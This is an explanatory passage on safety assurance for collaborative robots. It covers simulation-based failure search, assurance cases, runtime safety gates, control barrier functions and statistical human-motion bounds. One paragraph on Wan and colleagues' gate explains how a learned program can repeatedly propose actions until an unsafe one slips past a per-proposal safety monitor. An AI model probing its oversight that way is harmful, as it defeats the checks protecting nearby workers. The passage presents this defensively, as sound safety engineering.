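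The other version exposed a weakness of the method. It added up rewards over the whole run, so the pedestrian earned more by repeatedly approaching the robot than by colliding with it. The pedestrian learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, and step away so that the robot would start again. Someone who saw only the collision count might have concluded that the robot was safe. Huck and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each run.

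### From simulation to a real robot

A simulation may include a hazard that doesn't exist in the factory, which takes up some of an engineer's time, or leave out one that does. Huck and colleagues consider the second error more worrying and give an example from their own work, in which the virtual worker never strayed from the planned walking path.

In another example, the simulator for the box-moving robots converted positions in the image into positions in the room perfectly, so a badly calibrated camera could not cause a failure in simulation. The real camera above the parallel gripper had a fisheye effect that distorted the edges of the taller boxes. Engineers at Sycodal, where Reid worked, blamed this effect for the network's lower score on real images.

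Humeniuk and Reid also used the simulated failures to retrain the networks. When they repeated the failed tests, more than 99% succeeded, but the retraining had used images from those same tests. A fairer check used about 100 real images for each version. The suction gripper's network improved only from 0.911 to 0.915, although retraining had removed hundreds of its simulated failures. The parallel gripper's network improved from 0.723 to 0.822. So the simulated failures sometimes resemble real difficulties, but their number does not predict how much retraining will help.

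Humeniuk and Reid left tests on the real robots to future work, and Huck and colleagues did all their experiments in simulation. The work from 2025 and 2026 on robot action models makes it more plausible that weaknesses found in simulation carry over to real robots, since an unfamiliar camera position caused trouble in both. But whether a robot finishes a task is easier to compare between simulation and reality than whether it comes too close to a person, and Cui and colleagues counted their collisions only in a simulator.

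A manufacturer could test this on its own cell by repeating the twenty simulated runs with the smallest margins on the real robot, using a dummy arm on a motorised rail in place of the operator. If the real margins were consistently 8 centimetres smaller, the manufacturer could add that distance to the required clearance. If ranking the runs by real margin gave a completely different order, the simulator would be a poor guide to which situations are dangerous, however many violations it had produced.

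### An assurance case for the distance requirement

Test results become useful to an assessor when someone explains which claim they support. Adigun and colleagues derive assurance cases from the risk model. They infer that a goal holds from the claim that the risk of the harmful events is acceptable in a given situation, and they support that claim with evidence from simulations.

A short assurance case for the sorting robot might look like this, with invented test results:

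| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | While the arm is moving, every part of it stays at least the protective separation distance away from the operator's body. |
| Argument | A violation requires a wrong stopping distance, a late or missed detection, or a failure of the safety controller. The evidence addresses each of these. |
| Evidence on stopping | 50 measured stops with the heaviest permitted load |
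| Evidence on detection | Tracker errors and delays for 20 people in different clothing; 2,000 optimised and 3,000 random simulations without a violation; the 20 closest runs repeated with a dummy |
| Evidence on control | A certificate that the safety controller reaches performance level d |
| Assumptions | 300 to 2,000 lux at the belt; one operator, carrying nothing and moving no faster than 1.6 m/s; camera in its measured position; network unchanged since the tests |

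The table makes the weak points in the case easier to see. By the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, the 3,000 random simulations only support a violation rate below ln(20)/3,000, or about one in a thousand runs, with 95% confidence. If each run represents one reach and the operator reaches towards the arm 2,000 times a shift, that rate would allow about two violations per shift. The calculation also assumes that the random scenes occur as often in the simulation as at work.

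The 2,000 optimised runs are a harder test than the 3,000 random ones, but the two sets can't simply be combined. The optimiser chose its runs, so they don't represent ordinary work and can't be used to calculate a failure rate. An honest manufacturer would either weaken the claim or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the tracker, such as a limit on the arm's force.

The assumptions also need people responsible for them. The employer can measure the light, but only the manufacturer can guarantee that the network is unchanged. If a second operator starts helping during busy periods, the case no longer covers the cell, even if all the evidence in the case is correct.

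### What a clean search is worth

The main objection to this kind of testing is that it covers only the hazards and ranges included in the model. For example, in the same paper as the 100-lux rule, Adigun and colleagues suggest 100 to 10,000 lux as a possible range for the light level. A search within that range would not simulate the dark scenes that the rule is about.

The measure of danger can also miss hazards. In the 2021 experiments by Huck and colleagues, a robot moving more slowly than a set threshold, typically 0.25 m/s, counted as no risk. An arm that slowly clamped a finger against a box would therefore score zero, and the optimiser would search elsewhere, even though ISO sets its strictest force limits for clamping.

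Huck and colleagues accept that their methods can only find violations and cannot guarantee safety. A clean search, one that finds no violations, is still some evidence of safety, and planted flaws can be used to estimate how much. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a cell has a flaw like the protruding elbow. Random search missed that flaw in 7 of 10 attempts, so one clean search lowers the probability to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5), or about 41%. The weaker version of tree search missed it in 2 of 10, so one clean search lowers the probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. Three clean tree searches would lower it to less than 1% if they missed flaws independently. Ten attempts are too few for a precise miss rate, and these estimates apply only to flaws that resemble the planted one and appear in the simulator.

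One reply to the objection from supporters of risk-driven testing is to rank situations by risk, so that simulations go to the cases most likely to injure someone. The error count that Huck and colleagues used does something similar, because a worker is more likely to skip one step than to confuse four. Ranking makes good use of a limited number of simulations, but it leaves out any situation that nobody has listed.

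Another approach is to measure coverage, or how much of the possible range the tests have reached. Adigun and colleagues warn against one popular measure, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, because it has not proved effective at finding real-world problems. Situation coverage instead counts combinations of conditions outside the robot. In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander apply it to a collaborative manufacturing robot.

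The time needed to test every combination of conditions grows quickly. Five features with five bands each, such as very dark to very bright, have 3,125 combinations. At 280 seconds per simulation, one computer would need ten days to run each combination once. A well-chosen set of 25 runs takes less than two hours and can include every pair of bands. It includes only a fifth of the combinations of three, though, so it could miss a failure like the one at the conveyor belt, which involved the belt's speed, the operator's position and the camera's view. Coverage figures help testers find listed conditions that nobody has tested, but not features missing from the list, such as clothing.

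Operating experience is the strongest way to address gaps in the search model because it can reveal conditions the model leaves out. If an independent scanner stops the robot arm while the tracker reports an empty workspace, the engineer can check the recording, notice that the operator was wearing a reflective vest, and include vests in the next search. Each discovery adds a new condition to the model as well as more tests. But the scanner must be in place from the first day of operation, because the operator in the vest was already within reach of the arm when the tracker failed.

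## Enforcing requirements while the system runs

A conventional scanner that stops the arm even if the tracker has missed the operator is a simple safety layer, because it works independently of the learned software and can override it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual form of this design, which has three parts:

- The high-performance controller does the work. It can be a learned program, and nobody has proved it safe.
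- The safe controller is simpler and does less. In a robot arm, it may only be able to brake.
- The safety monitor decides whether the high-performance controller may continue or the safe controller has to take over.

A safety layer called a safety filter can change the learned controller's command just enough to make it safe, instead of switching to another controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of both designs. Filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the robot is moving, and they can make its commands fluctuate rapidly. Switching restricts the learned controller to states from which engineers have proved that the safe controller can recover. If they can prove this for only a small range of states, the robot often brakes unnecessarily.

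*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* presents SARA shield, a method that switches a robot arm between its intended movement and a braking manoeuvre. In each control cycle, the program takes the next short piece of the intended movement and adds a complete braking manoeuvre. It then calculates whether the arm could touch anyone at a harmful speed during either. If not, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. Because the arm starts from a standstill and always has a checked braking manoeuvre available, it can always stop safely. This assumes that nobody moves faster than a set limit and that errors and delays in measuring the person's position stay within known bounds.

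### Why only the safety layer needs proof

The design is appealing because engineers don't have to prove the learned controller safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safety layer gives the learned controller authority only when the safety assumptions hold. The sorting robot's classifier could then learn from every object without anyone repeating the safety argument, and later changes would be easier to approve.

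Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this holds. In their model, a learned program proposes actions, and a gate admits them or hands control to a proven fallback. The probability of a violation within T steps has an upper bound:

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α_t is the probability that the gate's set of permitted actions at step t contains an unsafe one, and η is the remaining risk in the fallback's safety case. No term depends on the learned program, so a manufacturer can retrain or replace it, even during operation.

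The program must be able to reach the motors only through the gate, and the gate must certify its whole set of permitted actions at once. Testing proposals one by one is not enough, because the program can keep proposing actions until an unsafe one passes. If the gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten unsafe proposals passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With fifty proposals, it is 92%. Wan and colleagues also warn against relaxing the check when the learned program reports high confidence. A classifier's certainty about an object's colour provides no information about the operator's hand.

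A fast controller running at 500 steps a second takes 1.8 million steps an hour, so even a one-in-a-billion risk per step adds up to a bound of 0.0018 per hour, far above the limit for performance level d. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a gate that calculates its permitted set by fixed rules. The only statistical risk then comes from the estimate of where the people and the robot are.

### What the safety layer cannot measure

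That estimate can fail if the sensors don't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose the arm sometimes hides the operator's hand from the camera. Let α be the probability that the gate permits a fast movement when the hand is there, and β the probability that it refuses the movement when no hand is there. Let δ measure how much the sensor readings differ between the two cases, from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings that never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that:

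α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the arm hides the hand completely, δ is 0, so a gate that permits the movement in 95% of cases when no hand is there also permits it in at least 95% of cases when one is. Better software cannot improve this. The designer can put up a screen that keeps hands out of the hidden area, permit only movements that are safe whether or not a hand is there, or use the fallback whenever the view is blocked.

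A safety layer also enforces only requirements expressed in measurable quantities. It can limit distance, speed and force, but it cannot measure whether the operator feels rushed. Learned software might estimate that, but according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable information produced by machine learning. In the paper's example, a vehicle's safety layer may not rely on lane boundaries detected by a learned component. Similarly, a collaborative robot's safety layer could not rely on a neural network's judgment of whether a hand is reaching for a part or resting.

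*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies this separation to a factory humanoid. The safety case relies on a light curtain that stops the robot when somebody crosses it. The robot also stops for obstacles that its laser sensor detects, but the safety case doesn't count this function because nobody has established its performance level.

Most social rules are therefore left to the learned controller, with no independent check. Designers can make a few measurable. For example, a light curtain above the belt could enforce a rule that the arm holds still for one second after a hand enters. It could not enforce the exception for an operator who waves the arm on, because it cannot recognise the gesture.

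### How a control barrier function works

A control barrier function lets a safety filter slow or redirect the arm gradually instead of waiting until it has to stop. Engineers build one in four steps:

1. They choose a safe set, for example every state in which the arm is at least C = 0.25 m from the person.
2. They define a function h that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. A simple choice is h = d − C, where d is the current distance.
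3. They require h to shrink no faster than in proportion to its own value: dh/dt ≥ −γh.
4. In each control cycle, a solver finds the command closest to the planned one that satisfies this constraint.

If the constraint always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so an arm that starts inside the safe set can approach the edge but never cross it. Parma and colleagues set γ to 9.65 per second in one of their controllers. When h is 0.50 m, it may fall at up to 4.8 m/s, which hardly restricts the arm. At 0.10 m the limit is 0.97 m/s, and at the edge h must not fall at all. A larger γ lets the arm come closer before the filter intervenes.

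The simple function d − C ignores the fact that an arm needs time to stop. Parma and colleagues therefore use the smallest distance they expect while the arm brakes:

h = d_min − C, where d_min = min over t of [d₀ − ∫₀ᵗ (v(s) + v_h(s)) ds]

The starting distance is d₀, and v and v_h are the speeds of the arm and the person towards each other. As in the classical formula, the arm starts braking after 0.15 s and decelerates at 2.5 m/s², but the calculation now assumes that the person's acceleration is constant, rather than their speed. The smallest distance can occur at the start, at the end of braking, or when the gap stops closing and begins to open. The controller calculates these candidate times directly and picks the one with the smallest distance.

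Suppose an arm moves at 1.0 m/s towards a person one metre away, who is approaching at 1.6 m/s. The arm needs 0.55 s to stop and travels 0.35 m in that time. If the person kept walking at the same speed, they would cover 0.88 m and the two would collide. The classical speed limit therefore allows the arm only 0.565 m/s. But suppose the person is slowing by 4 m/s², as somebody might when stopping at the belt. The gap then shrinks to about 0.35 m before it starts to open, so h is 0.10 m and the arm is still inside the safe set.

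The prediction is stricter than the classical limit if the person speeds up. An arm moving at 0.565 m/s would end up only 0.11 m from a person who accelerated at 2 m/s².

The extra speed in the first case depends on the person continuing to slow down. If they walk on at 1.6 m/s just after the measurement, the arm cannot brake in time and would hit them at about 0.3 m/s unless it moved out of the way. The 0.25 m clearance is meant to cover errors in the prediction, but this error is about 0.58 m.

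### 41 laps or 789

Parma and colleagues compared three controllers in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds. The arm repeatedly picked up and placed objects while the program replayed recorded human movements. The baseline was a standard speed limiter that kept the arm on its path and slowed or stopped it according to the classical formula. Method I used the barrier function as a filter and let the arm leave its path to avoid the person. Method II could also slow the arm along its path, and it limited how far each joint could stray.

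| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average share of planned pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limiter | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Method I | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Method II | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

A lap took about 15 seconds with Method I, 19 seconds with Method II and six minutes with the speed limiter. But Method I missed more than a third of its waypoints, and its evasive movements took the arm into the operator's workspace. A swerving arm is also hard for a co-worker to anticipate. Method II is the better compromise, although a sorting robot that missed 7% of its waypoints might still drop objects beside the boxes.

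The advantage over the speed limiter is probably smaller in practice, because recorded people don't step back to let a stopped arm continue or flinch when it swerves towards them. A real operator would soon learn how far away to stand for the arm to move again, which would help the speed limiter most. The baseline's figures are also inconsistent. At 15% of the planned pace, the arm should have completed roughly 150 laps, but it completed only 41, and Parma and colleagues do not explain why. Their comparison covers productivity and precision but not how often each controller let the arm come too close.

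### Testing the guarantee

Parma and colleagues' measurements on a real arm do not support their broad conclusion that their approach "mathematically guarantees safety". At times h was negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. They describe the separation distance at these times as below the permitted minimum and call the state potentially hazardous. Because h comes from a prediction, a negative value strictly means that the gap would fall below 0.25 m during braking, not necessarily that it already had. The arm was braking or starting to move away, but it could not reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues do not state how long these periods lasted or how small the gap became.

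The mathematics is valid only under these conditions:

- The arm starts inside the safe set.
- A command that keeps it there always exists, and the motors can carry it out.
- The measured positions, speeds and accelerations are correct.
- The person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes, or the clearance absorbs the difference.
- The solver finishes in every control cycle.

In the real test, people's movements changed faster than the controller predicted, and the motors couldn't compensate. If the solver finds no permitted command, the arm brakes as hard as it can, which is a sensible fallback but can come too late.

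The solver also missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. After a miss, the controller repeats its previous command. A single missed cycle does little harm, because an arm moving at 1 m/s travels only 2 mm in that time. A hundred in a row would add a delay of 0.2 seconds. In the example with the slowing person, an arm that kept its speed for that long would leave a gap of about 0.22 m, below the required clearance, instead of 0.35 m. Parma and colleagues do not say whether any of the missed cycles were consecutive. They ran the solver as a Python program on a desktop processor and give no performance level for it, so their safety layer is not the simple, certified kind that makes the design attractive.

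Increasing the clearance would prevent some of the breaches but make the arm slower. An integrator could also add a certified safeguard outside the barrier function. If that safeguard were the standard speed limiter, the arm would lose most of the extra laps. A limit on contact force would work better, because the arm could keep moving near people and a mistake would be less likely to injure anyone.

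### Putting a probability on human movement

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, predict a person's movement and put a statistical bound on the error. Cameras locate 13 joints of the body, and a network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict where each joint will be during the next 0.4 seconds. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A technique called conformal prediction turns these estimates into regions that should contain the joints:

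1. The researchers set aside recordings that they did not use to train the network.
2. For each prediction on these recordings, they divide the actual error by the uncertainty that the network estimated.
3. They find the ratio that 99.99% of the results do not exceed.
4. During operation, they multiply each new uncertainty estimate by this ratio. The result is the radius of a sphere around the predicted joint.

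SARA shield then checks whether the arm could touch any of these regions before it stops. The table compares the standard assumption, that any part of the body may move at up to 2.0 m/s in any direction, with two forms of conformal prediction. One calibrates each joint and moment separately, and the other uses a single, stricter ratio for all of them.

| Method | Median volume of the regions | Share of joint positions missed | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
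|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed limit of 2.0 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 5 in a million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Separate ratios | 0.090 m³ | 160 in a million | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Single strict ratio | 0.413 m³ | 1 in a million | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

With separate ratios, the regions are 7.6 times smaller than under the fixed speed limit, so the arm can keep working in more situations. The failure rate stays just below the limit of one in a million for level d, with a stated confidence of 99.999%. Thumm and colleagues obtained this rate by taking the test predictions that had missed at least one joint and replaying them at 265 billion random placements around a simulated robot. Four placements led to a dangerous contact.

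The bound applies to a person who spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the arm's path, but the sorting robot's operator may be there almost all the time. If the risk grew in proportion, the bound would rise 26-fold to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in 40,000 hours, which is far too high for level d. With the single strict ratio, it would rise to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and still meet the limit, so that version would be better for close work, even though its regions are larger.

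Conformal prediction assumes that new movements are exchangeable with the calibration recordings, which roughly means that they come from the same source, so shuffling old and new data would make no difference. Changed surroundings break this assumption. If a factory dims its lights or gives its workers bulky gloves, the 99.99% no longer applies, and the calculation doesn't show how far off it is.

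This problem may explain why the measured miss rate in the test was 1.6 in 10,000, above the target of 1 in 10,000. The researchers had calibrated the method on recordings of one person and tested it on another. The 99.999% confidence is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform with a varied workforce. They also removed every test movement faster than 2.0 m/s, so the result does not cover sudden thrusts of the hand.

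Thumm and colleagues' system includes a monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs. When it detects one, the system temporarily reuses its earlier prediction of the person's pose, which reduced interruptions by 24%. The monitor distinguished the training images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, but a worker in a reflective vest would be a harder and more relevant test. The statistical guarantee does not strictly cover reused predictions.

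In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it. Thumm and colleagues nevertheless call their failure rate "necessary but not sufficient" for level d. Their system has only one channel, so a hardware fault could disable it, and it assumes that exactly one person is present.

### What compliance costs on a production line

A factory trial gives a better idea of lost productivity than a simulation in which someone is always nearby. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed robot they installed on an electric-motor line at Neuromeka, the robot maker where they work. It inserted and soldered cables without a fence and made 108 motors in just over five hours. A network used data from a laser sensor to slow the arms to 70% of normal speed when someone entered an outer zone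 and stop them when someone entered an inner one. A coloured light showed workers which mode the robot was in.

Kim and colleagues compared safety methods by recording the production of ten motors with workers nearby and replaying the data. The last column is calculated from their normal production time of 159 seconds per motor.

| Safety method | Extra production time | Motors in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
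| No slowing or stopping | none | 181 |
| Learned monitor with fixed zones | 9% | 166 |
| Zones that grow with the arm's speed | 11% | 163 |
| Stop for anything within 0.2 m of the table | 23% | 147 |

Even the most cautious method slowed work far less than the speed limiter in Parma and colleagues' simulation, probably because workers came to load or unload the cell only every 12 to 15 minutes. The slowdown from keeping a distance depends mainly on how much time people spend nearby, so it would be much greater for the sorting robot, whose operator hardly leaves. As in the simulation, the recorded workers could not adapt to the robot.

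The learned monitor saved time compared with the simple stop, but the replay did not measure whether it missed more people. The monitor ignored anything that filled 0.1% of a zone or less. In a zone of one cubic metre, that is one litre, more than the volume of a hand. Kim and colleagues present the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

Kim and colleagues also found that, at 70% of normal speed, the arms could hit somebody with up to 0.295 joules of energy, which is within the limit of 0.49 for a hand but 2.7 times the limit of 0.11 for a face. They consider contact with the face unlikely because the arms work below head height, but a worker who bent down to inspect a solder joint would be at risk. Since energy grows with the square of speed, the arms would have to slow to 70% × √(0.11/0.295), or about 43% of normal speed, to meet the limit for a face. They did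 not calculate how much longer production would take at that speed.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these safety layers rely on stopping the robot, but a sudden stop can make an arm drop or spill its load. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which a fixed arm carried liquid. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm tilted less but needed 0.87 seconds to stop, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 1.4 m. A robot carrying hot liquid therefore has to start braking much earlier than one with an empty gripper, and its safety layer needs data on what the robot is carrying.

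A stop can also keep somebody trapped. If the arm has clamped a finger against a box, locking the brakes may maintain the pressure. SARA shield limits the energy of the initial impact, but it needs a separate reaction to relieve sustained force. The robot could detect the contact from changes in its motor currents and then move back, which is too slow to soften the initial impact much but can reduce the force that follows. In 1984 a robot pinned a worker against a pole, and he would have needed it to move away from him as well as stop.

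Humanoid robots have fewer safe ways to stop because cutting the power can make them fall. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a learned monitor that continuously estimates whether the robot could still stop safely from its current position and movement, and triggers the stop while it still can. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a choice between trying to stand still and falling in a controlled way. In simulation, its method stopped a humanoid successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 unfamiliar starting positions. This is a good result on a hard test, but it still means almost 6,500 failures. Because the fallback now includes learned software, engineers have to show that this software is safe.

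Designers need to choose the end state before the robot goes into service, and one end state may not suit every moment of a task. For the sorting robot, a list might look like this:

| Situation when the stop begins | Safe end state |
|---|---|
| Gripper is empty | Arm brakes and holds its position |
| Gripper holds a glass object | Arm brakes more gently and the gripper stays closed, even without power |
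| Gripper presses a finger against a box | Arm moves back until the pressure is gone |
| Arm blocks the way out | Arm stops but lets a person push it aside |

The list should also specify how the robot restarts. Kim and colleagues' robot arms resumed work automatically when people left, which saves time if the sensors have worked properly. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* requires a person to confirm a reset after every stop. For the sorting robot, a manual reset would make sense after any contact, because the software may not detect a finger still in the gripper.

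Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends interrupting a robot's task at random points by withdrawing its permission to act, then comparing what it does with the approved end state. A test that stops the arm only between objects would not reveal a gripper that drops glass when stopped halfway to the box. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.
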